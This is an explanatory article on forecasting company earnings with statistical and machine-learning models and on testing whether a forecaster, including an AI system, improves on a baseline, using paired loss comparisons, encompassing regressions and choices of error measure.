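Unusually high profits attract competitors, and unusually low ones force managers to cut costs or sell businesses, so both tend to fade. Evans, Njoroge and Ow Yong (2013), in *An Examination of the Statistical Significance and Economic Implications*, calculated an expected EPS for each US company from its past performance, financing and size, and found that about two thirds of the gap between actual and expected EPS closed within a year. If a company's expected EPS is $2.00 and it earns $3.00, its EPS should fall by about 67 cents the next year, other things being equal. Fama and French had earlier put the rate at about 38% a year, using a sample with fewer small and loss-making companies. The tests on past earnings alone had found little reversal, probably because a company's own history is a poor guide to its normal level of earnings.

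Losses fade faster than profits. A company can stay profitable for decades, but one that keeps losing money has to fix the problem, close the business or go bankrupt. In *Evaluating Cross-Sectional Forecasting Models for Implied Cost of Capital*, Li and Mohanram estimated the difference for US companies between 1969 and 2012. On average, about 94 cents of each dollar of profit carried over into the next year's earnings, but only 13 cents of each dollar of loss. One-off write-downs probably explain much of this. In *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2021) left such special items out of earnings and found that losses persisted about as much as profits.

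Profits that have not arrived as cash are also less likely to last. Suppose a manufacturer ships its dealers goods in December that they will struggle to sell. This year's profit goes up, but so do the dealers' unpaid bills, and next year they will order less or send goods back. The model in *Modeling Sustainable Earnings and P/E Ratios with Financial Statement Analysis* relies on accounting rules that make unsustainable earnings show up elsewhere in the accounts. In a survey of the research, *Financial Statement Analysis and Earnings Forecasting*, Monahan (2017) likewise concludes that earnings persist less when accruals are extreme.

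### A probability that earnings will rise

Ou and Penman (1989), in *Financial statement analysis and the prediction of stock returns*, boiled the accounts down to one number, the probability that a company's earnings would rise the next year. They used a stepwise logit regression. The procedure adds and drops candidate ratios one at a time and keeps those that significantly improve the fit to past data. It then multiplies each surviving ratio by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability:

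z = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ

Probability of a rise = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 0.4 gives 60%, and a score of −1 gives 27%. If the weight on inventory growth is negative, a company whose unsold goods are piling up gets a lower probability than another company with the same profit, whereas the random walk gives both the same forecast. Ou and Penman's *Accounting Measurement, Price-Earnings Ratio and the Information Content of Security Prices* (1989) argues that this kind of summary measure works because it separates profits that will recur from temporary ones.

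Earnings rise more often than they fall, so such a model's predictions of direction should be compared with the base rate of rises, not 50%. A stepwise search through many ratios will also keep some by luck. If 60 ratios were all useless, about three would still pass a 5% significance test. Only predictions for later years can show whether the surviving ratios are useful.

Hunt, Myers and Myers (2022) repeated the exercise with more data in *Improving Earnings Predictions and Abnormal Returns with Machine Learning*. Stepwise logit still predicted the direction of earnings well, although a trading strategy based on it earned only small abnormal returns. A random forest, a machine-learning method described below, was significantly more accurate. Different ratios mattered for high-tech companies than for manufacturers, but fitting a separate model to each group did not improve the predictions.

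A 60% probability that earnings will rise does not show whether they will rise by a cent or a dollar, so comparing errors in dollars with the random walk's requires a model that forecasts the amount.

### Four formulas

The models that forecast amounts are cross-sectional, which means they use one set of weights for many companies. They therefore need only a company's latest accounts, not a long history.

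The simplest is the first-order autoregression, where E is earnings and t is the latest year:

Eₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁Eₜ

When a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 1, this is the random walk. When a₁ is below 1, it pulls every forecast towards a common level, a₀ / (1 − a₁). If a₀ is 0.20 and a₁ is 0.90, that level is $2.00. A company that earned $3.00 gets a forecast of $2.90, and one that earned $1.00 gets $1.10.

Hou, van Dijk and Zhang (2012) added other items from the accounts:

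Eₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁Aₜ + a₂Dₜ + a₃DDₜ + a₄Eₜ + a₅NegEₜ + a₆ACₜ

A is total assets, included because a company with more assets has more resources to generate profits. D is the dividend, and DD is 1 for companies that pay one and 0 for the rest. Managers dislike cutting dividends, so paying one suggests that they expect profits to last. NegE is 1 for companies that made a loss and 0 for the rest. AC is accruals, and its weight should be negative because profits not backed by cash tend to reverse.

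Li and Mohanram's earnings-persistence model drops most of these and concentrates on the difference between profits and losses:

Eₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁NegEₜ + a₂Eₜ + a₃(NegEₜ × Eₜ)

For a profitable company, NegE is zero and the formula reduces to the autoregression. For a company with a loss, the starting point is a₀ + a₁ and the share of the loss that carries over is a₂ + a₃. The 94 cents above is the average of a₂, and the 13 cents is the average of a₂ + a₃.

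Their residual income model adds book value, B, and a broad measure of accruals, TACC:

Eₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁NegEₜ + a₂Eₜ + a₃(NegEₜ × Eₜ) + a₄Bₜ + a₅TACCₜ

The two extra terms come from a theory of how profits fade. Residual income, RI, is what a company earns beyond the return r that shareholders require on their capital, so RIₜ = Eₜ − rBₜ₋₁. The theory assumes that next year's residual income depends on this year's, on book value and on accruals:

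RIₜ₊₁ = w₁RIₜ + w₂Bₜ + w₃TACCₜ

Replacing each RI by its definition and solving for next year's earnings gives

Eₜ₊₁ = w₁Eₜ + (w₂ + r)Bₜ − w₁rBₜ₋₁ + w₃TACCₜ

Li and Mohanram add the terms for losses and leave out the earlier book value, Bₜ₋₁, which made almost no difference to the results. The weight on B should be positive, because a company with more capital should earn more.

The ratio-based forecast of $2.06 in the earlier example could have come from this model. Suppose the company earned $2.00 a share, has a book value of $16.00 a share and accruals of $1.50, and the weights are a₀ = 0.10, a₁ = −0.20, a₂ = 0.85, a₃ = −0.65, a₄ = 0.02 and a₅ = −0.04. These are invented, but not far from the averages that Li and Mohanram estimated. NegE is zero, so the forecast is

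0.10 + 0.85 × 2.00 + 0.02 × 16.00 − 0.04 × 1.50 = 2.06

If accruals had been $5.00 instead, the forecast would have been $1.92, a fall in earnings. If the company had lost $2.00 a share, with everything else the same, the forecast would have been

0.10 − 0.20 + (0.85 − 0.65) × (−2.00) + 0.32 − 0.06 = −0.24

The random walk would have predicted another loss of $2.00.

### Why the older models disappointed

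Li and Mohanram compared three of these models with the random walk on 119,653 yearly observations of US companies between 1969 and 2008. The table gives their errors as a percentage of market value.

| Model | Average error, one year ahead | Median error, one year ahead | Average error, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 10.0 | 2.9 | 15.4 |
| Hou and colleagues' model | 12.7 | 4.0 | 21.5 |
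| Earnings persistence | 9.2 | 3.1 | 14.6 |
| Residual income | 9.2 | 3.1 | 13.9 |

The Hou model used far more information than the random walk and did worse on every measure. The difference was among small companies, where the Hou model's average error one year ahead was 21.0%, compared with 15.5% for the random walk. Among large companies the two errors were nearly equal, at 4.3% and 4.4%.

This is partly because Hou and colleagues estimated the model on total dollars of earnings, so giant companies largely determined the weights. In Li and Mohanram's estimates, paying a dividend adds about $2.6 million to a company's forecast earnings, whatever the company's size. That is 13% of market value for a company worth $20 million, but only about 0.01% for one worth $20 billion. Re-estimating the model on earnings per share made it more accurate, but it was still less accurate than the random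 walk.

One year ahead, the other two models had average errors 8% smaller than the random walk's, though this difference was only weakly significant, and their median errors were larger. So they improved forecasts for a minority of companies with erratic earnings but did slightly worse on the typical company. Ordinary regression, the usual way to estimate the weights, makes this more likely because it minimizes squared errors, so one miss of 50 cents counts as much as 25 misses of 10 cents. The weights therefore suit companies with extreme results and make forecasts somewhat less accurate for steady companies, where last year's figure was already a good forecast.

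Evans and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by minimizing absolute errors, so that a miss of 50 cents counts only five times as much as one of 10 cents. They also gave their model more inputs, including recent changes in earnings, special items, share splits, and payments to shareholders and lenders. One year ahead, the model beat the random walk in 54% of the cases in which the two forecasts differed in accuracy, and the median gain was 0.07% of the share price, or less than 3 cents on a $40 share. Five years ahead, it beat the random walk in 57% of cases, with a median gain of 0.34%. The analysts' consensus was slightly more accurate than the model at one year but less accurate from two years ahead onwards.

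More elaborate methods did not seem to help. Gerakos and Gramacy (2013) compared many models, including random forests, using 40 years of company data. The random forests failed to beat the random walk, and Chicago Booth's *In Finance, Humans Were the First Machines* sums up the overall result as simpler models outperforming more complex ones. Monahan wrote that the random walk "performs too well", since its success conflicts with standard economic assumptions and with how people teach and practise the analysis of accounts. He concluded that models estimated across many companies were not much better, but thought researchers had not yet used them to their full potential.

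### Models trained on the whole accounts

Cao and You suspected that the older models failed because they used only a few broad totals and straight-line relationships. They gave their models 28 items from the accounts, such as sales, inventories, debt and tax, plus the change in each since the year before, for a total of 56 inputs. A model with so many inputs risks overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that will not recur.

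Three of their six methods were linear, like the formulas above. One was an ordinary regression on all 56 inputs. The other two, LASSO and ridge regression, penalize large weights, which makes the model less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. LASSO can also drop an input by setting its weight to exactly zero.

The other three methods can capture nonlinear relationships and interactions between inputs. A decision tree sorts past companies into groups with yes/no questions, such as whether a company made a loss or whether its cash flow exceeded $1.50 a share. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that most reduces the squared error within the resulting groups. The forecast for a new company is the average of what the past companies in its group earned a year later. A single tree overfits easily, so a random forest averages many trees, each grown from a random sample of the companies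 and inputs. Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors. The last method, a neural network, passes weighted sums of the inputs through one or more layers of nonlinear functions.

Cao and You used cross-validation to choose how complex each model should be, except for the ordinary regression. They split the past data into five parts, fitted each version of a model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five, and kept the version with the smallest errors. They think Gerakos and Gramacy skipped this step, which might explain why the earlier random forests failed. Gerakos and Gramacy also used fewer inputs and did not include changes from the year before.

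The table shows the percentage by which each model reduced the random walk's average error, which was 7.64% of market value one year ahead. Dividing each reduction by 100 gives the model's skill score against the random walk.

| Model | Reduction in average error | Median error compared with the random walk's |
|---|---|---|
| Residual income (best older model) | 3.07% | higher |
| Three linear methods | 5.83–6.31% | slightly lower, not significantly |
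| Neural network | 6.67% | slightly higher |
| Random forest | 8.64% | significantly lower |
| Gradient boosting | 8.86% | significantly lower |
| Average of the three nonlinear methods | 9.87% | 5.55% lower |

The tree-based models were the first in this line of work to beat the random walk clearly on both average and median error. Both kinds of tree model did so, which means the result doesn't depend on picking the better one afterwards. When Cao and You divided errors by total assets instead of market value, the nonlinear average was still 8.59% better than the random walk. The linear methods' lead was no longer significant, and none of the older models had a smaller average error than the random walk.

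The gain is modest in dollar terms, with the average miss on a $40 share falling from $3.06 to $2.76. The nonlinear average explains only 18.57% of the variation in companies' earnings changes, compared with 12.73% for an average of five older models. These methods can't predict most of the change in a company's earnings over a year from its accounts.

The gain also varies across companies. The nonlinear average's error was 15.21% lower than the random walk's among the fifth of companies with the most volatile earnings, and 17.71% lower among the fifth with the largest accruals. Among the fifth with the most stable earnings, it was 4.44% lower, and an average of the linear methods did about 2% worse than the random walk. A new model tested mainly on volatile companies could therefore look much better than one tested on stable ones.

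Current earnings were the most important input in the tree-based models, and operating cash flow also ranked near the top. More surprisingly, so did income tax and its change from the year before. Tax authorities calculate profit by their own rules, so a company that reports a large profit but owes little tax may have low-quality earnings. The random forest also learned from the data that losses persist less than profits, while older models needed a special term to capture this.

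Cao and You then ran an ordinary regression with five inputs: earnings, operating cash flow, book value, tax and the change in tax. Its average error was 7.13%, lower than that of every older model and of the regression with all 56 inputs (7.20%). It achieved about two thirds of the nonlinear average's improvement. Cao and You seem to have chosen the five inputs after seeing which ones mattered over the whole period, so a forecaster at the time might have done somewhat worse.

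### Forecasting from similar companies

Easton and colleagues took almost the opposite approach and used only two years of earnings. Their method, k-nearest neighbours, forecasts a company's earnings from what happened next at past companies with similar histories. They divided the company's earnings in each of the latest two years by its current market value, then searched ten earlier years of data for the 90 most similar pairs of figures. For each of these neighbours, they looked up the following year's earnings, again as a share of market value. The forecast was the median of the 90 results, multiplied by the company's own market value.

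The paper illustrates the method with Walmart in 2010, using ten neighbours and five years of history to keep the example small. The neighbours came from many industries, and one of them was Walmart itself a year earlier. The neighbours' median earnings in the following year were about 7.6% of market value. Walmart's market value was $202.3 billion, so the forecast for 2011 was about $15.4 billion.

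Easton and colleagues used data up to 1995 to choose two years and 90 neighbours, then tested the method on 62,710 yearly observations from 1998 to 2018. The errors are again percentages of market value.

| Forecast | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, two years of earnings | 6.80 | 2.56 |
| Random walk | 7.28 | 2.65 |
| Earnings persistence | 7.15 | 3.04 |
| Hou and colleagues' model | 7.14 | 3.07 |
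| Nearest neighbours, profit margin and asset turnover | 8.10 | 3.60 |

The nearest-neighbour forecast beat the random walk by 6.6% on average and by less on the median. It also did better for companies without analyst coverage, with an average error of 10.21 against 10.82 for the random walk. The older regressions again beat the random walk on average but did worse on the median.

In the last row, matching companies on profit margin (profit divided by sales) and asset turnover (sales divided by assets), two standard tools of financial analysis, gave much worse forecasts than matching on earnings. Adding accruals to the two years of earnings didn't help either. Easton and colleagues attribute this to the curse of dimensionality, which means that the closest companies become less close with every extra figure that has to match. This is a weakness of matching and does not prove that the extra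 figures are worthless, since trees can leave out inputs that don't help. It is unclear whether Easton and colleagues' method would beat Cao and You's trees, because they did not test one against the other, and the two studies cover different years and define earnings differently.

Unlike the regressions, the method lets users tell in advance which forecasts to trust less. The more the 90 neighbours' later earnings differed, the larger the forecast error tended to be.

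### Which ratio-based model to use as the baseline

A new forecasting model can easily look impressive next to a weak regression. By Li and Mohanram's numbers, a forecast that simply repeated last year's earnings would have had a skill score of 0.21 against the Hou model. If a language model that reads the accounts beats a regression that uses only a few broad totals, that may show only that the regression was bad.

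The ratio-based baseline should now be a trained nonlinear model, such as gradient boosting, a random forest or an average of several such models. Its inputs should include the detailed items in the accounts and their changes from the year before. The evaluator should train it only on earlier years and use cross-validation to set its complexity. Cao and You date their forecasts three months after the financial year ends. If the new model forecasts later than that, the baseline also needs the quarterly reports published since.

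If training such a model is too much work, the five-input regression and the nearest-neighbour method are easier substitutes. An evaluator should also report results for the random walk, and should give both median and average errors, because so many models have beaten the random walk on one measure but done worse on the other.

The case for a nonlinear baseline looks even stronger outside the United States. In a preliminary draft of *Machine Learning, Earnings Forecasting and Implied Cost of Capital*, Chattopadhyay, Fang and Mohanram (2022) found that the best machine-learning models were 3–6% more accurate than the best older model on US companies. In a sample from 61 countries, the older models were less accurate than the random walk, while gradient boosting often improved accuracy by more than 10%. Accounting rules and economies differ widely between countries, so one linear formula is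 unlikely to suit all of them.

Forecasts more than a year ahead also need a check for overreaction, where a model predicts a large change and the actual change tends to be smaller. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023), in its November 2025 version, reports that machine-learning forecasts of earnings show almost no bias one year ahead but strong overreaction at two years. The paper attributes this to noisy data and to regularization, the kind of penalty on complexity that LASSO and ridge regression use. If a baseline predicts a rise of 40 cents over two years and such predictions have typically come out at 30, a rival could beat it by shrinking every predicted change by a quarter. The evaluator can test on earlier years whether such shrinking helps and, if it does, build it into the baseline.

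## How can one test whether a forecast adds to a baseline?

An evaluator can use a paired comparison to test whether a model is more accurate than the baseline, or an encompassing regression to test whether the model adds information to the baseline. Paired comparisons often need many hundreds of questions to detect a realistic gain, and which forecaster comes out ahead can change depending on how the evaluator averages, scales and trims the errors.

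### Comparing losses question by question

Diebold and Mariano (1995) devised the standard test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate. The evaluator picks a measure of loss, such as the squared gap in the Brier score or the absolute error in EPS, and subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's on every question:

dᵢ = baseline's loss on question i − model's loss on question i

A positive d means that the model was closer. If the questions are independent, the test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

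t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. A t above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, meaning two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

Subtracting one forecaster's loss from the other's on each question helps because questions usually differ in difficulty far more than forecasters differ in skill. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, scored 12 versions of an AI forecasting system on 400 ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for 2.7%. If two forecasters' losses each have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions and their correlation is 0.875, the question-by-question differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the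 forecasters answered separate sets of questions, each would need eight times as many to estimate the average difference as precisely.

Now suppose the model's true gain in Brier score is 0.01 and s is 0.1. With 400 independent questions, the standard error is 0.1 / √400 = 0.005, so the gain is two standard errors. That sounds like enough, but luck pushes the measured gain below the true one about half the time, and the evaluator would then miss it. To detect the gain 80% of the time, the evaluator needs

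n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / gain² = 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 784

or about 800 questions. The 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out a formula of this kind for tests of language models and suggests that the creators of new tests use it to decide how many questions to commission.

When a small sample does show a significant gain, it also exaggerates the size of that gain. With 100 questions the standard error is 0.01, so a measured gain must be about 0.02 or more to be significant. This model's true gain is about 0.01, so any evaluator who finds it significantly better has overestimated its gain by a factor of about two or more.

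Gains over a strong baseline may be smaller than 0.01. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated AI forecasters with an advantage of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market price, and calculated that detecting it would take 2,200 to 15,500 forecasts. These figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.13 per question, slightly more than in the example.

The standard deviation of an improvement across questions can determine whether it is statistically significant. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another, using 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. It measured log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. When different models deliberated with the same information, their loss fell by 0.020, which was significant (p = 0.017). When each model had different information,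 the loss fell by slightly more, 0.022, but this was not significant (p = 0.18) because the changes varied twice as much from question to question.

A non-significant result therefore does not show that two forecasters are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two kinds of neural network with a simple forecast that the S&P 500 share index would close at the same level as the day before. Over 966 days, the simple forecast had a smaller squared error than either network, but neither difference was statistically significant (the test statistics were 1.35 and 1.15). The paper concludes that the sample was too small to show a difference.

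### Outcomes that move together

All these sample sizes assume independent questions. If the differences for any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a tiny correlation is expensive. Suppose an evaluator has forecasts for 1,000 companies in one year, and the differences for any two companies have a correlation of 0.01 because the same economy affects them all. The 1,000 companies are then worth about 91 independent ones, and ten such years are worth about 910, not 10,000.

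One remedy is to treat each year as a single observation. Cao and You estimate their regression coefficients separately for each of 45 years, then test the average of the 45 results. This gives up most of the apparent sample size, but a recession that hits thousands of companies at once counts as only one unusual year.

Questions about world events can also have linked outcomes. ForecastBench asks some questions again on later dates, so Murphy's 400 questions contained 355 distinct ones. It also scores some questions at several horizons, so the 400 produced 791 outcomes. Some questions asked whether it would be warmer on a later date at one of 29 French weather stations. Temperatures at these stations had an average correlation of 0.93, so one cold week would give most of those questions the same answer.

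Murphy used a paired bootstrap to estimate how much the gap between two forecasters could vary by chance. This method draws a random sample of the results, with replacement, and recalculates the gap, thousands of times. Because outcomes for the same question at different horizons are linked, the evaluator can draw whole questions, each with all its horizons. Murphy did this when comparing versions of the same system, but drew individual outcomes when comparing it with rival systems and with a baseline, so the uncertainty in those comparisons is probably somewhat larger than reported.

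Long-range forecasts also overlap in time. Three-year forecasts made in 2020 and 2021 share two of their three years, so their errors tend to be similar. The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this by adding the covariances between nearby differences to the variance of the average:

Variance of d̄ ≈ (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / T

T is the number of forecast dates, h is the horizon, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. With few dates, these covariances are hard to estimate. If the estimates are 1, −0.3 and −0.3, the sum in brackets is −0.2, which is impossible for a variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently at realistic sample sizes. A standard correction for small samples also multiplies t by

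√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T)

For 20 yearly forecasts made three years ahead, this lowers t by about 13%.

The naive baselines that evaluators most want to use can make the problem worse. Suppose a rival forecast is compared with a forecast of the long-run average. If profits shift to a permanently higher level, the long-run average will be too low for years, and the differences in loss between the two forecasts will stay high for years too. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the Diebold–Mariano test can then fail to detect that the baseline is less accurate.

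### The encompassing regression

Somebody who already has the baseline needs to know how far to move towards the model's forecast when the two differ. The encompassing regression estimates this from past outcomes:

outcome − baseline = w × (model − baseline) + error

If w is 0.3, the best forecast lies three tenths of the way from the baseline to the model. If w is 0, the baseline encompasses the model, so the model adds nothing to it. If w is 1, the model makes the baseline redundant.

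The best weight depends on the size of each forecaster's errors and on how far the two make the same mistakes. Let the baseline's errors have a standard deviation of σ_b and the model's σ_m, with a correlation of ρ between them, and suppose that neither forecaster is biased. The mixture's error is (1 − w) times the baseline's error plus w times the model's, and its variance is smallest when

w = (σ_b² − ρσ_bσ_m) / (σ_b² + σ_m² − 2ρσ_bσ_m)

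Suppose σ_b is 1 and σ_m is 1.2, so that the model is clearly less accurate.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the model | Standard deviation of the mixture's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 32% | 0.93 |
| 0.83 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | −88% | 0.94 |

With independent errors, the mixture's error is 23% smaller than the baseline's, even though the model is less accurate than the baseline. A plain average of the two would do almost as well, with an error 22% smaller. If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.83 (1 / 1.2), the model adds nothing. In general, a less accurate forecast should get a positive weight only if this correlation is below σ_b / σ_m, the ratio of the baseline's error to the model's.

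Above that point, the best weight on the model is negative, because the model makes the same errors as the baseline, only larger. If the model's forecast is far above the baseline, the baseline is probably too high as well, so it helps to adjust the baseline downward, away from the model. Evaluators usually test only for positive weights.

An encompassing test can also need far fewer questions than an accuracy test. In the first row of the table, 100 independent outcomes would be enough to estimate the 41% weight with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. An evaluator who ran only a paired comparison would discard this model.

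### When the form of the regression matters

The regression above forces the two weights to add up to one. Fair and Shiller preferred a freer form, which estimates both weights and an intercept:

outcome = a + b₁ × baseline + b₂ × model + error

Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, show that the two forms can give different results, especially for forecasts that do not come from a fitted statistical model. Suppose a crowd is overconfident. Events it rates at 90% happen 70% of the time, and those it rates at 10% happen 30% of the time. A language model forecasts 50% for every event. The restricted regression gives the model a weight of 0.5, because moving the crowd's forecasts halfway towards 50% turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%. Yet the model's forecasts contain no information about which events are more likely. The freer form produces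 the same corrected forecasts without the model, using a weight of 0.5 on the crowd and an intercept of 0.25.

A cautious AI forecaster could get credit for new information when it has only made an overconfident baseline's forecasts less extreme. The freer form avoids this error when the miscalibration is linear, as it is here. Otherwise, the evaluator should correct the baseline's calibration using earlier questions before testing whether the model adds to it.

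For yes/no questions, the evaluator can run the regression on log-odds instead, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(chance of yes) = a + b₁ × logit(baseline) + b₂ × logit(model)

Suppose the estimates are a = 0, b₁ = 0.7 and b₂ = 0.4. If the baseline gives 30% and the model 60%, the combined forecast is 39%. If both give 80%, it is 82%, because the weights add up to more than one, so agreement between the two counts as extra evidence. The combined forecast always stays between 0 and 100% and, unlike a linear regression, treats the gap between 1% and 5% as large. *Combining probability forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2011) found that whether one forecast encompasses another may depend on how they are combined, so evaluators should choose between the linear and logistic forms before they see the results.

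Alur and colleagues used a linear combination of their AI system's forecast and the market price, with nonnegative weights that added up to one. On the heavily traded markets where the system was less accurate than the price, it still got about a third of the weight. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the system was more accurate, it got 87% and the price got 14%. They conclude that the price added nothing there, but the 95% interval for the price's weight ran from 0 to 58%, so the data are also compatible with a weight of one half.

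When weights can't be negative, a useless forecast will often get a small positive weight by luck. A mixture will also nearly always do better than either forecast alone on the questions used to choose its weights. A fairer test is to estimate the weights on some questions and score the mixture on others. Alur and colleagues did this by leaving out one question at a time. On the ForecastBench questions, their mixture scored 0.079 and the AI system alone 0.075 (lower is better), so adding the price made the forecasts slightly worse.

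### What analysts add to statistical forecasts

Harris and Wang, in *Model-Based Earnings Forecasts vs. Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, ran encompassing regressions on US companies' earnings from 1976 to 2015. Their model forecasts earnings from a company's accounts and share price. Across 87,309 one-year-ahead forecasts, it missed by an average of 6.0% of the share price, compared with 6.3% for the analysts' consensus and 6.8% for the random walk.

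The difference from the analysts was highly significant, with a t-statistic of 10.7, but that calculation seems to treat every company and year as independent. The sample has about 2,200 companies a year, and if the differences for any two of them had a correlation of 0.01, as in the example of the 1,000 companies, the t-statistic would be a little above 2.

The analysts still added something. The regression on both forecasts was

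EPS = −0.22 + 0.80 × model + 0.31 × consensus

If the model forecasts $2.00 and the analysts $2.20, the combined forecast is $2.05. The negative intercept corrects for the analysts' optimism. The model alone explained 41.6% of the variation in earnings, and combining it with the analysts' forecasts raised this to 44.0%, so the analysts added a little information.

Five years ahead, the analysts' forecasts were clearly less accurate than the model's, with an average error of 7.8% of the share price against 7.0%. But they still had a significant weight of 0.13, and adding them raised the explained variation from 9.4% to 10.6%.

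Harris and Wang left the random walk out of these regressions, but Lacina and colleagues tested analysts' forecasts against it directly. They used the restricted form of the regression and divided every term by last year's earnings. The table shows the weight on the analysts' forecasts, and the remaining weight is on the random walk.

| Year forecast | Analysts' weight against the random walk |
|---|---|
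| First | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 0.46 |
| Fifth | 0.42 |

If a company earned $2.00 last year and analysts expect $3.00 in the fifth year, the best combined forecast is about $2.42, which includes roughly two fifths of the predicted rise. Letting the random-walk forecast grow with the economy hardly changed the weights on the two forecasts.

The two studies seem to disagree about the first year. When Harris and Wang combined the analysts' forecasts with those of a first-order autoregression, which is close to a random walk, the analysts got a weight of only 0.39 and the autoregression 0.76. The results probably differ partly because Harris and Wang used analysts' forecasts from the first month after the previous year's results, while Lacina and colleagues used forecasts from June, when companies had usually published their first-quarter results.

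The definition of earnings also matters. Harris and Wang scored all the forecasts against net income from the accounts, which includes many one-off charges that analysts usually leave out of their forecasts. Lacina and colleagues used earnings from I/B/E/S, which adjusts the reported figures to the analysts' definition. An analyst who correctly forecasts $2.20 before a write-down of 50 cents is exactly right against the I/B/E/S figure and 50 cents too high against net income. Evaluators of AI forecasters therefore need to tell the model which definition they will use, and use the same one for the baseline.

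### Removing the baselines from a forecast

Another way to test for new information is to remove the part of the model's forecasts that the baselines can predict. The evaluator regresses the model's forecasts on the baselines and tests whether the residuals (the part the regression cannot explain) predict the outcome. With ordinary regressions on the same data, this gives the model's forecasts the same weight as a single regression of the outcome on all the forecasts. It also lets the evaluator test whether the residuals predict other things.

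If a language model had produced every forecast by mixing the consensus and last year's figure in the same proportions, all the residuals would be zero, and there would be nothing left to test, even if the forecasts were accurate.

Cao and You removed from their machine-learning forecasts what the random walk and five older statistical models already predicted. The remainder, or residual, should not have predicted later returns if share prices already reflected it. Each month they ranked companies within their industries by the residual from the average of the three nonlinear methods. Shares in the top fifth then returned about 0.72 percentage points a month more than those in the bottom fifth. The gap was 0.41 points when they gave larger companies more weight and adjusted for five common risk factors. The residuals also predicted the errors in forecasts that analysts made after the accounts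 were available, so the analysts had apparently missed some of the same information.

However, a linear regression removes only straight-line relationships. A model given only last year's earnings could learn that losses fade faster than profits. Its forecasts would then not lie on a straight line, so the regression would leave residuals that probably predict earnings, even though the model had only made better use of last year's figure. Cao and You's baselines include models that treat losses separately, which reduces this problem. An evaluator can remove more of it by using a flexible method, such as gradient boosting, to predict the model's forecasts from the baselines.

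### How to measure the errors

The same forecasts can beat or lose to a baseline depending on how the evaluator summarizes the errors. The table shows Lacina and colleagues' results for the fifth year.

| Measure | Analysts | Random walk | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, % of share price | 7.06 | 6.34 | Random walk |
| Median error, % of share price | 2.31 | 2.48 | Analysts |
| Average error, % of the forecast itself | 54.8 | 55.9 | Analysts |
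| Median error, % of the forecast itself | 49.0 | 52.1 | Analysts |

All four differences are statistically significant. The first two rows give different results because the analysts were slightly closer on the typical company but made more very large errors. The better measure depends on the purpose. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies may care most about the average error, while somebody who wants a forecast for one ordinary company may prefer the median error.

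The third row has a different problem. It divides each error by the forecast itself, which favours higher forecasts. Suppose a company earns $2.00, an analyst forecast $3.00, and the random walk forecast $1.00. Both missed by a dollar, but the analyst's error is 33% of the forecast and the random walk's is 100%. Analysts' long-range forecasts are usually too high, so this measure tends to favour them. When Lacina and colleagues divided both errors by the company's actual earnings instead, the random walk was closer by an average of 13.7 percentage points.

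Dividing the forecast error by actual earnings treats both forecasters alike, but a 10-cent error is 5% for a company that earns $2.00 and 1,000% for one that earns a cent. Dividing by the share price, as the Bradshaw study did, avoids this, but it excludes cases without a price, which can change the sample. Lacina and colleagues had 22,615 fifth-year cases without requiring a price and 10,782 when they required one, so the table's rows cover different sets of companies as well as using different measures.

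Researchers also limit the effect of extreme errors, and this can reverse a result too. Lacina and colleagues counted every error above 100% as 100%. Suppose a baseline misses by 10% on nine companies and by 300% on a tenth, while a model misses by 12% on the nine and by 150% on the tenth. The model has the smaller average error, at 25.8% against 39%. With a cap at 100%, both errors on the tenth company count the same, so the baseline wins with an average of 19% against the model's 20.8%.

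Some trimming is sensible, because a single typing error in a database could otherwise decide the result. Harris and Wang left out companies with share prices below a dollar, companies with negative book value, and those with the most extreme accounting figures or forecasts. An evaluator can apply rules like these on the day of the forecast. Dropping the largest errors afterwards is riskier, because it removes the cases the forecasters found hardest. An evaluator who does this should also report the untrimmed results.

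### Missing forecasts

Forecasters are hard to compare when they answer different questions, even if all the questions come from the same benchmark. In Murphy's comparison, the author's own system had an overall Brier Index of 73.3 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5, a gap of 2.8 points. But Grok had answered only the first of two sets of questions. On that set, Murphy's system scored 71.9, so the gap was 1.4 points and not significant.

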